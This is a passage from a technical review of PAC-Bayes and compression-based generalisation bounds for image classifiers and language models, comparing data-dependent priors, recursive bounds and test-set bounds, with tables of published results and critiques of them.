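| Data set | Compressed size | Upper limit on error | Previous best |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.4 KB | 11.6% | 21.7% |
| MNIST, starting from an SVHN network | 0.4 KB | 9.0% | 16.1% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.8 KB | 32.8% | 46.5% |
| FashionMNIST, starting from a CIFAR-10 network | 0.9 KB | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.2 KB | 58.2% | 89.9% |
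| CIFAR-10, starting from an ImageNet network | 1.0 KB | 35.1% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.1 KB | 94.6% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, starting from an ImageNet network | 2.8 KB | 81.3% | 98.1% |
| ImageNet | 46.3 KB | 93.5% | 96.5% |

SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, FashionMNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-100 has 100 classes instead of ten. Apart from the ImageNet figure, the last column comes from the Gaussian method of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, which Lotfi and colleagues ran themselves on most of these data sets. Its 21.7% for MNIST is lower than the 30% that two other groups obtained with similar priors, but still nearly twice the compression result. (For ImageNet, the paper's text gives 94.1% instead of 93.5%.)

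Most of the improvement came from the random subspace. When Lotfi and colleagues replaced it with pruning and kept the other steps, the compressed MNIST network grew to 6.5 KB and its error bound rose to 47.9%. The compressed CIFAR-10 network grew to 57.8 KB, and its bound became vacuous.

The compression also reduces accuracy. The published file sizes and limits, when put into the kl form, imply training errors of about 4% for the MNIST network and about 32% for the CIFAR-10 network trained from scratch. A larger file would allow fewer errors but increase the penalty.

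### Language models and the loss of the next token

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the preceding text. Its usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. Guessing uniformly among V tokens gives a loss of ln V, which is 10.8 nats when V is 50,000.

Ordinary PAC-Bayes bounds require independent examples, which for text means whole documents. But modern language models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents. Finzi and colleagues explain that a non-vacuous document-level bound requires compressing the model more than 100-fold, which ruins its performance. They therefore bounded the expected loss when only the next token is redrawn and its training context stays fixed, averaged over all positions in the training data. A concentration inequality for dependent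 sequences lets them count each of the D training tokens as an example. The resulting guarantee covers new continuations of the training contexts, but not new documents.

They compressed the weights of Pythia, a family of open language models, by rounding each weight to 4 bits. Because the loss has no upper limit, they also mixed the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. The bound on the expected loss of the rounded and mixed model is

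training loss of the original model + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + (increase in training loss from rounding).

Here C is essentially the description length in nats divided by D, and Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token.

Finzi and colleagues used about 20 training tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. At 4 bits per weight, C is 4 × 0.693/20 = 0.139. With V = 50,000, C ln V is 1.50 nats and √(2C) is 0.53. The other two terms add a fraction of a nat. If the training loss is 2 nats, the limit is a little above 4 nats, which is twice the training loss but far below the 10.8 nats of uniform guessing. At this value of C, about 12% of the certified model's probability comes from the uniform distribution, so the mixing is also substantial.

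The bound fell as the models grew from 70 million weights into the billions. The two largest penalties stayed constant because the numbers of bits and tokens per weight were fixed, so the fall came from lower training loss, less variation in the loss, and less damage from rounding. Finzi and colleagues left out the largest model, with 12 billion weights, because rounding did not work properly on it.

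To find out whether C itself falls as models get larger, they also estimated the information in a model from its training curve by adding up how far the loss exceeded its final value during training. This estimate grows roughly with the square root of the number of weights, so the information per token shrinks. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, call the estimate non-rigorous because nobody has a decoder that could rebuild the model from that many bits.

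Their own method supplies a decoder. It encodes a student model through the process that trained it:

1. The student and the decoder's copy of it start from the same random weights.
2. The student generates numbered candidates for its next batch of training text, using a random seed that the decoder knows.
3. A teacher model, trained on real text, helps to select one candidate. The selection rule makes the accepted batch follow the teacher's distribution instead of the student's.
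4. The file records the number of the accepted candidate, and both copies of the student train on that batch.

When the teacher and student make nearly the same predictions, the accepted candidate tends to come early, so its number is short. The average length of each entry in bits is about the KL divergence of the teacher's distribution from the student's. The decoder can repeat the student's whole training without access to the teacher or the real text, so the teacher may depend on the sample in any way.

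With a Gaussian prior, the student's learning rate affects only Q, but in this scheme it is part of the decoder. Qiu and colleagues tuned it on a small model, and encoding that choice strictly takes a few more bits.

For models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, the code takes roughly one bit per weight. That reduces C to 0.035, and the sum of C ln V and √(2C) falls from 2.03 nats to 0.64. The code length per weight also decreases as a power of model size, which is a second reason the limit tightens as models grow. Qiu and colleagues tested models of up to a billion weights on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, and obtained lower limits than a hypothetical 4-bit code would give even with no loss of accuracy.

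On OpenWebText, the models predicted single characters from a set of 96, so uniform random guessing has a loss of 4.56 nats. With 2 billion training characters, the generalisation bound fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats as the model grew from 1.7 million to 247 million weights. When the amount of data grew with the model instead, the gap between the bound and the training loss was 0.26 nats for the largest model.

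Nobody has produced these files. The encoder would have to search through a number of candidates that grows exponentially with the divergence, so Qiu and colleagues sampled text directly from the teacher and calculated how long the file would be. A bound requires only that the code exists. It depends on the actual file length rather than the average, but Qiu and colleagues estimate with 99% confidence that the two differ by less than 1% for a model with 100 million weights.

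### A pretrained checkpoint as the prior

The decoder may contain a complete pretrained network if that network is independent of the sample. The file then needs to describe only how fine-tuning changed it. Starting from the ImageNet network in this way reduced the CIFAR-10 limit from 58.2% to 35.1% in the table above. The starting network was larger than the one trained from scratch, but the change to it fitted in 1.0 KB.

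In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) applied this to Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with four billion weights. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems or code that must pass tests. They first trained a teacher with many adjustable weights, then trained a much more restricted student to imitate it. The student differed from Qwen3.5-4B by 16 numbers at each of 249 places in the network, 3,984 in all. They rounded each number to one of five values and stored the result in 3,426 to 7,987 bits.

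Their bound is a lower limit on accuracy. With b bits and m training questions, its main penalty is

√( [ b ln 2 + 2 ln b + ln(3/δ) ] / 2m ).

Because the model writes its answers at random, they sampled 64 answers per question, which adds one eighth of this penalty. They estimated the training accuracy from 4,096 questions instead of all of them, which costs another 2.2 percentage points. At 95% confidence the totals are:

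| Task | Questions | Size of the update | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 bits | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits | 8.3 points |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits | 6.0 points |

The certified accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the measured accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B before fine-tuning. The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy.

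This guarantee holds only if the questions used to measure accuracy had no influence on pretraining. The checkpoint may have been trained on other material about the same subject, since a prior may depend on the distribution. But if it had memorised the answers to all the mathematics questions, the model could score 100% after a one-bit update, and the formula would certify an accuracy of about 97.5% even if the model failed on every new question. Partial contamination also invalidates the guarantee, and the bound has no term for the size of the resulting error.

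It is doubtful that the condition holds here. The general-knowledge questions come from public collections such as MMLU, Med-QA and LegalBench, which were published years before Qwen3.5 was released in February 2026. Zhu and colleagues list what they fixed before fine-tuning but do not discuss whether pretraining included the questions. A low score before fine-tuning would not rule this out, because a short update could teach the model the answer format and so let it give answers it had already memorised. Questions written after the checkpoint's release would satisfy the condition.

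### Prompts as short descriptions

One can adapt a language model by changing its prompt, the input text that specifies the task, instead of its weights. The prior is then a distribution over texts, and another language model can supply it. The penalty for a prompt is the negative logarithm of its probability under that model. Akinwande and colleagues obtained tight bounds this way in 2023, but they needed large data sets.

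Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried to do the same with at most 160 labelled examples. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to recognise hate speech in ETHOS, a public collection of online comments. They made suitable prompts more probable by first giving the language model some introductory text.

The "informative" prior used a hand-written introduction saying that the aim is to find labels for hate speech detection. The introduction contains no examples, so it qualifies as data-independent if its author wrote it without consulting the sample. With this prior, the search found the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which had a penalty of 17.4 nats. The prompt had a training error of 13.1%, a test error of 11.2% and a reported upper limit on its error of 46.8% at 90% confidence. Without any introduction, the best limit was 88.2%.

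A third, data-dependent prior used an introduction fitted to successful prompts from an earlier search. This prior is valid only if that search used other examples. Its bound of 69.5% was worse than the bound from the hand-written description of the task, which gave the best result.

The formula that Madras and colleagues give yields about 61% for these figures, not the reported 46.8%. The tighter kl form gives 37%, so the prompt does have a non-vacuous bound. However, their search tested promising prompts on more examples, so the sample size depended on the results. A union bound over all sample sizes up to 160 would raise the 37% bound to about 40%, provided every prompt was tested on the examples in the same random order. The condition on pretraining also applies here, because Gemini is part of the classifier and ETHOS was public before Gemini was released.

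### The compressed network is not the original

If a network is trained normally and compressed afterwards, the guarantee applies only to the compressed version. The original network could in principle behave quite differently on new inputs. Lotfi and colleagues leave open whether the guarantee can extend to the original, and Qiu and colleagues state that their code covers the student network, not the teacher.

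*Bound to Disagree* (2026) replies that a measured disagreement between the two networks can carry the guarantee across. Whenever the original makes an error, either the compressed network makes the same error or the two networks give different answers. Therefore

risk of the original ≤ risk of the compressed network + probability that they disagree.

Measuring how often a compressed network disagrees with its original requires new inputs but no labels. Suppose the 1,000-byte network from the first example disagrees with its original on 3% of 10,000 new images. At 95% confidence, the true disagreement rate is at most 3.4%. Adding this to the compressed network's error bound of 14.4% shows, with at least 90% confidence, that the original's error rate is at most 17.8%.

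The method works well only when compression changes few answers. The disagreement rate is at least the difference between the two error rates, so an original that is more accurate than its compressed version gets a higher limit. If compression raised a CIFAR-10 network's error rate from 16% to 32%, the two versions would disagree on at least 16% of images, and a limit of 58.2% for the compressed version would become a limit of at least 74.2% for the original. Labelling the fresh images would usually give a much tighter limit, so the method is most useful where inputs are plentiful and labels are expensive.

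### Does compressibility explain generalisation?

Lotfi and colleagues argue that compressibility explains a large part of why neural networks generalise. Networks that fit real labels have short descriptions, and the bound then implies low error on new data. They prefer data-independent priors for this argument, because a prior trained on data leaves the learning that produced it unexplained.

Their experiments support this by showing that damage to the structure of a data set affects both compressibility and generalisation. With shuffled CIFAR-10 labels, every bound was vacuous, as it must be by the earlier counting argument. Shuffling the pixels of the images made convolutional networks, which rely on neighbouring pixels, much harder to compress. Fully connected networks do not use the arrangement of pixels, and their bounds did not change. On rotated digits, networks designed to treat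 rotated images alike were more compressible than ordinary ones. The random batches of SGD, by contrast, made little difference. Training LeNet-5 on all the MNIST images at every step gave a bound of 11.2%, compared with 11.6% for SGD.

These experiments support a link between compressibility and generalisation. A short description is sufficient for generalisation but not necessary, and Lotfi and colleagues do not claim that every network that generalises is compressible. Their networks are also compressible partly because training confined them to a small subspace, which ordinary training does not do.

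A description length also depends on the decoder. The theorem gives a tighter bound for networks that have short descriptions in a code chosen in advance, rather than for short programs as such. A convolutional architecture, for example, already encodes the knowledge that neighbouring pixels belong together, and this adds nothing to the length of the compressed file. When the decoder includes a pretrained checkpoint, it contains nearly all of the model's knowledge, so the few thousand bits in Zhu and colleagues' work can account for the effect of fine-tuning but not for how a language model learned mathematics. In Picard-Weibel and colleagues' terms, a code succeeds when its prior gives enough probability to classifiers with low error, but why training finds such classifiers remains unexplained. Similarly, Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that a training curve can be evidence that a model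 contains little information without explaining why.

The bounds conflicted most clearly with experience on model size. Lotfi and colleagues got their best CIFAR-10 bound from a network with only slightly more weights than training examples. The bound became worse for larger networks, although these usually generalise better. They suspected that their compression method was too weak for large networks.

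The results of Qiu and colleagues support that suspicion for language models. At the same loss, their larger models had shorter codes than the smaller ones, and so did larger ensembles. Part of this advantage comes from computation, because decoding a model means repeating its training, which takes more computation for a larger model. Qiu and colleagues expect that smaller models would also have shorter codes with a more powerful decoder.

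## Can part of the training data build the prior, and does this beat a test set?

Training the prior on part of the data gives much tighter upper bounds on the error rate than centring it on the initial weights. For a fully connected network on ten-class MNIST, Dziugaite and colleagues reduced the bound from 30.3% to 3.1% by training the prior on 70% of the examples. But the other 30% could have served as an ordinary test set. When researchers recomputed 14 published results in this way, the test set gave the tighter bound in 13 of them.

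### Splitting the sample

The procedure has four steps:

1. Pick m of the n training examples without regard to their content, and train a network on those m alone. Centre the prior P on the result.
2. Train the posterior Q on all n examples.
3. Measure the empirical risk of Q on the n − m examples that the prior never saw.
4. Apply the bound with n − m in place of n.

Writing R̂_rest(Q) for the empirical risk on the remaining examples, the PAC-Bayes-kl bound becomes

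kl( R̂_rest(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√(n − m)/δ) ] / (n − m).

This is valid because, once the first m examples are fixed, P is a fixed distribution and the other n − m examples are still independent draws from D, so the usual proof applies to them. The bound fails with probability at most δ whatever the first m examples are, so it also fails with probability at most δ overall. Q may depend on all n examples because the theorem covers every Q at once.

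The bound should divide the divergence between Q and the prior by the number of examples that were not used to build the prior. A common mistake is to divide by all n examples because Q was trained on all of them. Suppose the 60,000 MNIST images have random labels, and the prior reproduces the first 42,000 labels but gives every labelling of the other 18,000 images the same probability. If Q reproduces all the labels, the divergence is 18,000 × ln 10, or 41,447 nats. The network errs on 90% of new images, since the labels are random. Dividing by 18,000 gives an upper limit of 90% on the error rate, which is correct, but dividing by 60,000 gives 49.9%, which is too low.

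Measuring the empirical risk on all n examples is also wrong. A network that memorised the first 42,000 random labels and does no better than chance on the rest gets 27% of all n examples wrong. If Q equals P, the formula would then give an upper bound of less than 28% on its error rate.

*Recursive PAC-Bayes* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to a 2006 paper by Amiran Ambroladze, Emilio Parrado-Hernández and John Shawe-Taylor. According to Dziugaite and colleagues, that paper used data to estimate a good distribution-dependent prior. The three found that setting examples aside for the prior did not always help, and they returned to data-dependent priors in 2012 with Shiliang Sun.

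### When a smaller divergence makes up for the lost examples

The oracle prior is the average of Q over all possible samples. The expected divergence of Q from this prior is I(W; S), the mutual information between the weights and the sample. If the prior may depend on the first m examples, S_m, the best choice is the average of Q over all samples that begin with those examples. The expected divergence is then the conditional mutual information I(W; S | S_m), which measures how much information the weights contain about the remaining examples, given the first m.

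For the linear bound with a fixed constant β, Dziugaite and colleagues proved that the second prior gives an expected bound at least as tight as the first exactly when

I(W; S)/n − I(W; S | S_m)/(n − m) ≥ 2(1 − β) b + ln(1/δ) · m / ( n(n − m) ).

Here b is the expected difference between the final classifier's error on the remaining examples and its error on all n. (The published proposition has n − m instead of n in the last term, but the proof leads to the form given here.)

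The left-hand side, which they call the information rate gain, is the reduction in divergence per example, measured in nats. Suppose the oracle prior has an expected divergence of 20,000 nats on 60,000 examples, or 0.33 nats per example. Using half the examples to build the prior is worthwhile only if the divergence falls below about 10,000 nats. If it falls to 2,000, the divergence per example drops to 0.07 nats. If both halves of the data influence the weights equally and the divergence falls to exactly 10,000, the split gains nothing.

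The terms on the right are usually small. If the m examples are a random subset, chosen independently of the order of training, b is zero on average. In the example above, the last term is 0.00005 at δ = 0.05. Splitting therefore helps when the prior's examples disproportionately influence the final weights, as in the 100-example problem, where the first 24 inputs supplied nearly all the variance.

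### Two training runs with a shared beginning

Nobody can compute the best prior for a real network, so Dziugaite and colleagues approximated it with the paired SGD runs mentioned earlier, which share their initial weights and their first pass through the first m examples. One run then continues on all n examples until its training error reaches a chosen level, and its final weights become the centre of Q. The other continues on the first m examples only, and its weights become the centre of P. With the same variance σ² for both distributions, the penalty per remaining example is

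KL(Q‖P)/(n − m) = ‖μ_Q − μ_P‖² / ( 2σ²(n − m) ).

They chose the stopping time of the prior's run from a short list, picking the one that brought the prior's weights closest to those of the full run. A union bound covers this choice and the choice of σ.

Increasing m brings the two sets of weights closer together but leaves fewer examples to divide by. For a fully connected network on MNIST, the penalty was smallest when the prior used more than 20% of the data. For LeNet-5, the best share was below 10% on both MNIST and FashionMNIST. The best share was larger with smaller batches, probably because they make SGD more random.

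Dziugaite and colleagues also tried replacing the examples missing from the prior's training run with fresh ones from the same distribution. Once the run used 40% of the training data, the fresh examples no longer brought the prior closer to the final weights.

With Q centred on the weights found by SGD, the best MNIST bound was about 11%. The 3.1% bound comes from a separate experiment, in which Q was trained to minimise the bound instead of the training error. That classifier had a test error of 2.2%, compared with 11.6% for the same method with no data in the prior. (These are averages over ten random seeds.) On CIFAR-10, the 20-layer network ResNet-20 reached a bound of about 23% and a test error of about 20%, compared with a test error of about 16% from ordinary training.

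The 3.1% bound is computed on 18,000 examples, so KL(Q‖P) can be only about 15 nats if Q's error on those examples equals its test error. In Dziugaite and Roy's experiments, the optimised Gaussians around the initial weights had divergences of more than 5,000 nats. Nearly all the learning behind the 3.1% bound therefore took place before the prior was fixed.

### How much data to give the prior

Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021), in *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks*, varied the prior's share on six data sets. Five of them are tables of measurements, and the sixth is MNIST. The middle columns give the upper limit on the error rate for each share:

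| Data set | Training examples | 0% | 10% | 50% | 90% | Test error, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioresponse | 3,000 | 53.1% | 34.4% | 29.1% | 34.5% | 22.9% |
| Spambase | 3,700 | 48.5% | 21.3% | 12.7% | 18.2% | 4.5% |
| Har | 8,200 | 78.9% | 7.2% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Mammography | 8,900 | 3.8% | 2.4% | 2.3% | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| Electricity | 36,200 | 44.1% | 24.4% | 23.3% | 22.3% | 19.2% |
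| MNIST | 60,000 | 32.1% | 8.2% | 3.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |

Using even 10% of the data to build the prior improved every certificate, most of them greatly. The best share above that depended on the size of the data set. Giving 90% to the prior left 6,000 examples for the MNIST bound but only about 300 for Bioresponse, where the certificate was 5.4 percentage points worse than with an even split. The classifiers were at least as accurate with 90% as with 50% on all six data sets, so where a certificate was worse, it was only because fewer examples were left to measure the risk.

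The certificate also depends on how the prior is trained. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues set aside 5% of the prior's examples to choose which version of the prior to keep, and this improved the certificate on four of the six data sets. In another experiment, they cut MNIST to 15,000 training images and trained the prior on a tenth of them. The certificate was 11.0% with ordinary training of the prior and 6.5% with mixup, a method that trains on blends of two images and their labels.

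Choosing among several priors by their certificates adds a union-bound penalty. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues searched a grid of 144 combinations of prior settings, which corresponds to a penalty of ln 144, or about 5 nats. If the data were split evenly between building the prior and computing the certificate, this would raise the MNIST certificate by about 0.1 percentage points but the Bioresponse certificate by more than one point, because only 1,500 Bioresponse examples would remain for the certificate. Tuning the prior only on the examples used to build it avoids the penalty.

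### Recursive PAC-Bayes

Splitting the data discards some information about the prior. A prior trained on 40,000 examples enters the formula in the same way as one trained on 40, and only the remaining examples determine how precisely the bound measures the risk. If an analyst splits the data into several blocks and uses the posterior from each as the prior for the next, the only sample size in the final bound is that of the last block.

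In 2019, Zakaria Mhammedi, Peter Grünwald and Benjamin Guedj partly addressed this with a reference classifier trained on the same examples as the prior. They bounded the reference classifier's risk and the excess loss, which is the difference between Q's risk and the reference's. Two similar classifiers make many of the same errors, so the difference between their losses varies less from example to example than either loss does. But both parts of the bound still used only the examples that had not trained the prior.

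Wu and colleagues replaced the reference classifier with the previous posterior and gave it a weight γ, normally below 1. Starting from a prior Q₀ fixed in advance, they write the risk after block t as

R(Q_t) = [ R(Q_t) − γ R(Q_{t−1}) ] + γ R(Q_{t−1}).

They bound the bracketed term using Q_{t−1} as the prior, and bound R(Q_{t−1}) the same way one step earlier. At the first step, they apply an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound to R(Q₁), with Q₀ as the prior.

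This recovers information because Q₁ is a posterior relative to Q₀, and a posterior may depend on the data in any way. The analyst trains Q₁ only on the first block but can measure its risk on the whole sample. With 60,000 examples in six equal blocks, the bound on R(Q₁) uses all 60,000. The bound on the next excess loss uses the last 50,000, and so on down to 10,000 at the final step. Every block after the first helps train a new posterior and test the earlier ones. The union bound divides δ among the six steps.

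If γ is ½ at every step, the first bound has a weight of 1/32 in the final bound. A loose first bound of 30%, typical for an uninformed prior, therefore adds less than one percentage point. The rest of the final bound comes from the excess losses of the later steps. The analyst must choose each γ using only earlier blocks, because tuning γ on the examples used to measure the excess loss would bias the estimate.

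Suppose, for example, that Q and the previous posterior each err on 20% of examples, and that on 4% of examples exactly one of them errs. With 5,000 examples, the standard error is 0.57 percentage points for Q's error rate and 0.35 points for the excess loss with γ = ½. This advantage of smaller variation disappears when errors are very rare, because the plain error rate then also varies little.

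The usual kl bound cannot exploit this. As the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains, it takes no account of variance and so destroys the advantage of working with excess losses. Wu and colleagues therefore split the excess loss into yes-or-no quantities. With γ = ½, the excess loss on one example is −½, 0, ½ or 1, depending on which of the two classifiers errs. It equals

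−½ + ½·[at least 0] + ½·[at least ½] + ½·[equal to 1],

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The kl bound is tight for each bracket separately, and adding the three results gives a limit on the excess loss.

In experiments by Wu and colleagues, the recursive bounds were significantly tighter than those from earlier methods, including ordinary splitting. The last step still uses only the last block of data, so the final posterior has to stay close to the previous one.

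In *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*, Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025) applied the method to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. They trained policies to control simulated walking robots, froze each policy, and ran it for 100 episodes. They then trained a second network on these episodes to predict the policy's return, its total future reward with later rewards counting for less. The certificate bounds the error of these predictions.

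Splitting the episodes into six blocks generally gave the tightest bounds. On Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot that falls over easily, the six-block bounds were about as tight as those the non-recursive methods obtained from twice as much data. For well-trained policies, the correlation between the recursive bound and the prediction error on 100 further episodes was above 0.9 in almost all the environments.

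Tasdighi and colleagues present such certificates as a way to quantify the risk that a robot malfunctions. But a low prediction error does not mean that the robot is safe, because a policy that always makes the robot fall at the same moment has a very predictable return. The theorem also assumes independent examples, whereas the states within an episode are correlated. Tasdighi and colleagues kept only some of the states from each episode, which reduces the dependence but may not remove it. They did not compare their certificates with a plain test bound on held-out episodes.

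### Fourteen certificates recomputed as test bounds

An analyst who has trained a prior on m examples can stop there and use the other n − m examples as a test set. For a single network fixed in advance, the kl bound holds with only ln(1/δ) as the penalty. In *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, Picard-Weibel and colleagues compared this with 14 certificates published by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues in 2020 and 2021. All figures are for 96.5% confidence, and the percentage after each CIFAR-10 network is the prior's share of the data:

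| Data set and network | Test error of the prior's centre | Test bound | PAC-Bayes certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 7.7% | 9.4% | 14.0% |
| Bioresponse | 26.1% | 29.1% | 31.8% |
| Har | 2.4% | 3.1% | 3.5% |
| Electricity | 22.1% | 22.9% | 22.3% |
| Mammography | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| MNIST, fully connected (2021) | 2.5% | 2.7% | 3.4% |
| MNIST, fully connected (2020) | 2.0% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
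| MNIST, convolutional | 1.04% | 1.20% | 1.55% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers, 50% | 25.2% | 25.8% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers, 70% | 21.7% | 22.5% | 23.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 13 layers, 50% | 19.1% | 19.7% | 21.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 13 layers, 70% | 15.8% | 16.5% | 17.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, 50% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 19.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, 70% | 14.9% | 15.6% | 16.7% |

The test bound is tighter in every case except Electricity, partly because its logarithmic term is smaller. With 30,000 examples, the PAC-Bayes penalty is 9.2 nats even if Q equals P, compared with 3.4 nats for the test bound. The PAC-Bayes certificate also covers a stochastic classifier, and noise in the weights usually adds errors. For the PAC-Bayes bound to be tighter, Q must improve on P enough to offset both disadvantages.

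Picard-Weibel and colleagues reconstructed the test bounds by assuming that the prior's central network would have the same error on the certification examples as on a separate test set. They also counted 60,000 training images for CIFAR-10 instead of 50,000. Correcting the count raises the test bounds by less than 0.1 percentage points, so it does not change any of the comparisons.

The exception is less stable. The table uses the 2021 runs in which no examples were set aside to select the prior. When examples were set aside, the prior for Electricity had a test error of 20.5%, which gives a test bound of 21.3%, lower than the PAC-Bayes certificate of 22.1%. For MNIST, the same change leaves the two methods almost equal, at 3.05% for the test bound and 3.0% for PAC-Bayes.

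Picard-Weibel and colleagues give an example in which a PAC-Bayes bound improves on a test of the prior. It has two classifiers, one with no errors on 500 examples and one that errs on half of them. A prior with equal weight on both has an average error of 25%, so no test bound for it can be much lower. If the posterior shifts the weight to the classifier with no errors, Catoni's bound gives 6.2% at 95% confidence. However, testing both classifiers separately and applying the union bound gives 0.7% for the better one. The example shows that a posterior can improve greatly on its prior, but not that PAC-Bayes makes better use of the data than a test set does.

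The published divergences show that Q barely moved from P in practice. In the 12 runs of the 2021 experiment with and without selection of the prior, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used half the data to build the prior and reported the divergence per certification example. Multiplied by the number of certification examples, the divergence is below 1.5 nats in every run. Picard-Weibel and colleagues point out that a narrow prior, which keeps the noise from adding errors, also forces Q to stay very close to P.

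These small divergences also explain why larger networks did not have larger penalties, a result that had surprised Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. On MNIST, a network with 16,100 weights had a certificate of 7.1%, and one with 1.7 million weights had 2.8%. They suggested that each weight moves less in a larger network, or that the priors were so good that Q stayed close to them. Picard-Weibel and colleagues support the second explanation. A larger network trained on the prior's examples already makes few errors, so Q gains less from moving away from it. The low penalty then reflects the accuracy of the prior, which the bound does not explain.

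### What a data-dependent prior leaves unexplained

Lotfi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion through compression. They trained a network on 20%, 50% or 80% of the data and used it as the starting point for the restricted training described in the previous section. The prior favoured networks that differ from the starting point by a short description. The certificates were far tighter than those with data-independent priors:

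| Data set | Data-independent prior | Data-dependent prior | Prior's share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.6% | 1.4% | 50% |
| FashionMNIST | 32.8% | 10.1% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 16.6% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.6% | 44.4% | 80% |
| ImageNet | 93.5% | 40.9% | 50% |

For every data-dependent result, the search over the number of adjustable parameters selected zero. The posterior was therefore exactly the network trained on the first part of the data, and the PAC-Bayes bound was a test bound on the rest, loosened slightly to account for the search. Lotfi and colleagues concluded that such a bound cannot explain generalisation, because all the learning happens in the prior, which the bound does not constrain.

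They also compared the two kinds of prior by description length. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the training images and the decoder, but only the sender has the labels. The sender can transmit a compressed network and then the information needed to recover each label from the network's predicted probabilities. If the total is much shorter than a plain list of the labels, the labels must have structure, because at most a fraction 2^(1−c) of random labellings can be shortened by c bits. The 50,000 labels of CIFAR-10 take 20.3 KB as a plain list, and the best network of Lotfi and colleagues reduced this to 8.6 KB. Fewer than one in 2^95,000 random labellings could be shortened this much.

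With a data-dependent prior, the short file describes only the change from the prior to the posterior. The receiver cannot use it without the prior, which contains information from the first part of the labels. Lotfi and colleagues therefore say that a data-dependent bound does not provide a lossless compression of the training data.

This is slightly too strong. The sender could transmit the first 40,000 CIFAR-10 labels uncompressed, and the receiver could then repeat the prior's training and decode the other 10,000 labels from a short file. But this would save at most 4.1 KB, the size of a plain list of the last 10,000 labels, compared with the 11.7 KB that the data-independent code saved. This code also doesn't explain why training on the first 40,000 examples produced a good predictor.

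### What the posterior adds to a test score

Dziugaite and colleagues anticipated the comparison with a test set and replied that a test set must stay out of training, whereas Q depends on every example. A test score can show that a network generalises but not why. A bound with a data-dependent prior also measures how far the examples not used to build the prior move the weights, relative to the noise that the classifier tolerates. If they move the weights only slightly, training is stable in a sense that could help explain why the network generalises.

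For certification, PAC-Bayes has the advantage, in principle, of using every example. Practitioners often test a network trained on part of the data and then retrain on all of it. The test bound does not cover the retrained network, but a PAC-Bayes bound can. On Electricity, training on the second half of the data reduced the central network's error from 22.1% to 20.3% and added about one nat of KL divergence, which is why PAC-Bayes beat the test bound in that row of the table.

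In most of the other experiments, the additional training achieved little. With prior selection and half the data used to build the prior, the stochastic classifier's average error on Spambase fell from 6.7% to 6.5%, while an ordinary network trained on 95% of the data had an error of 4.5%. On Bioresponse the error did not fall. The bound's penalty kept Q from making full use of the examples available to it. Training on most of the data and testing on the rest therefore usually gives the lowest certified error rate.

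The reply is more convincing when the goal is explanation, but only for the later part of training. By the earlier argument, memorising random labels in the examples not used to build the prior would add about 2.3 nats of divergence per label in a ten-class task. A small divergence therefore rules out memorisation of those examples as the reason for the low empirical risk. It does not explain how the network learned from the examples used to build the prior, which is what Lotfi and colleagues and Picard-Weibel and colleagues want explained.

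The stability argument also applies to a looser bound than the 3.1% and 23% figures. Dziugaite and colleagues describe the training that produced those two bounds as a new learning algorithm, not as a study of SGD. Their evidence about SGD is the bound for SGD's own weights, about 11% on MNIST.

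## Can the prior depend on all the training data if the bound pays for it?

The prior can depend on all the training data if no single example affects it much. If replacing one image among 60,000 barely changes the prior, the prior mostly reflects the distribution D, and the bound can include a penalty for its small dependence on the particular sample. The resulting bounds are valid but have so far been loose for neural networks. The best MNIST figures in this section are 15% and 21%, whereas test bounds for networks on the same task are below 3%.

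A simple average can use every example and still depend mainly on D. Replacing one of n vectors of length at most 1 moves their average by at most 2/n. For n = 60,000, the average lies within 0.02 of its expectation with probability 97.5%. A prior centred on the average is therefore almost the same as one centred on the expectation, which does not depend on the sample. *PAC-Bayes Bounds with Data Dependent Priors* (Parrado-Hernández, Ambroladze and colleagues, 2012) used an "expectation prior", which needs no separate data set, for support vector machines (linear classifiers trained with a penalty on large weights). The weights of a neural network are not a simple average, so limiting the influence of one example on them is harder.

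### Weighting the prior by the true risk

The oracle prior is the average posterior over all samples, which nobody can compute. For Gibbs posteriors, *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* replaces it with a distribution that has an explicit formula. Let p₀ be a density over weights fixed in advance, and define Q and P by

q(w) ∝ p₀(w) e^(−τR̂(w)) and p(w) ∝ p₀(w) e^(−τR(w)).

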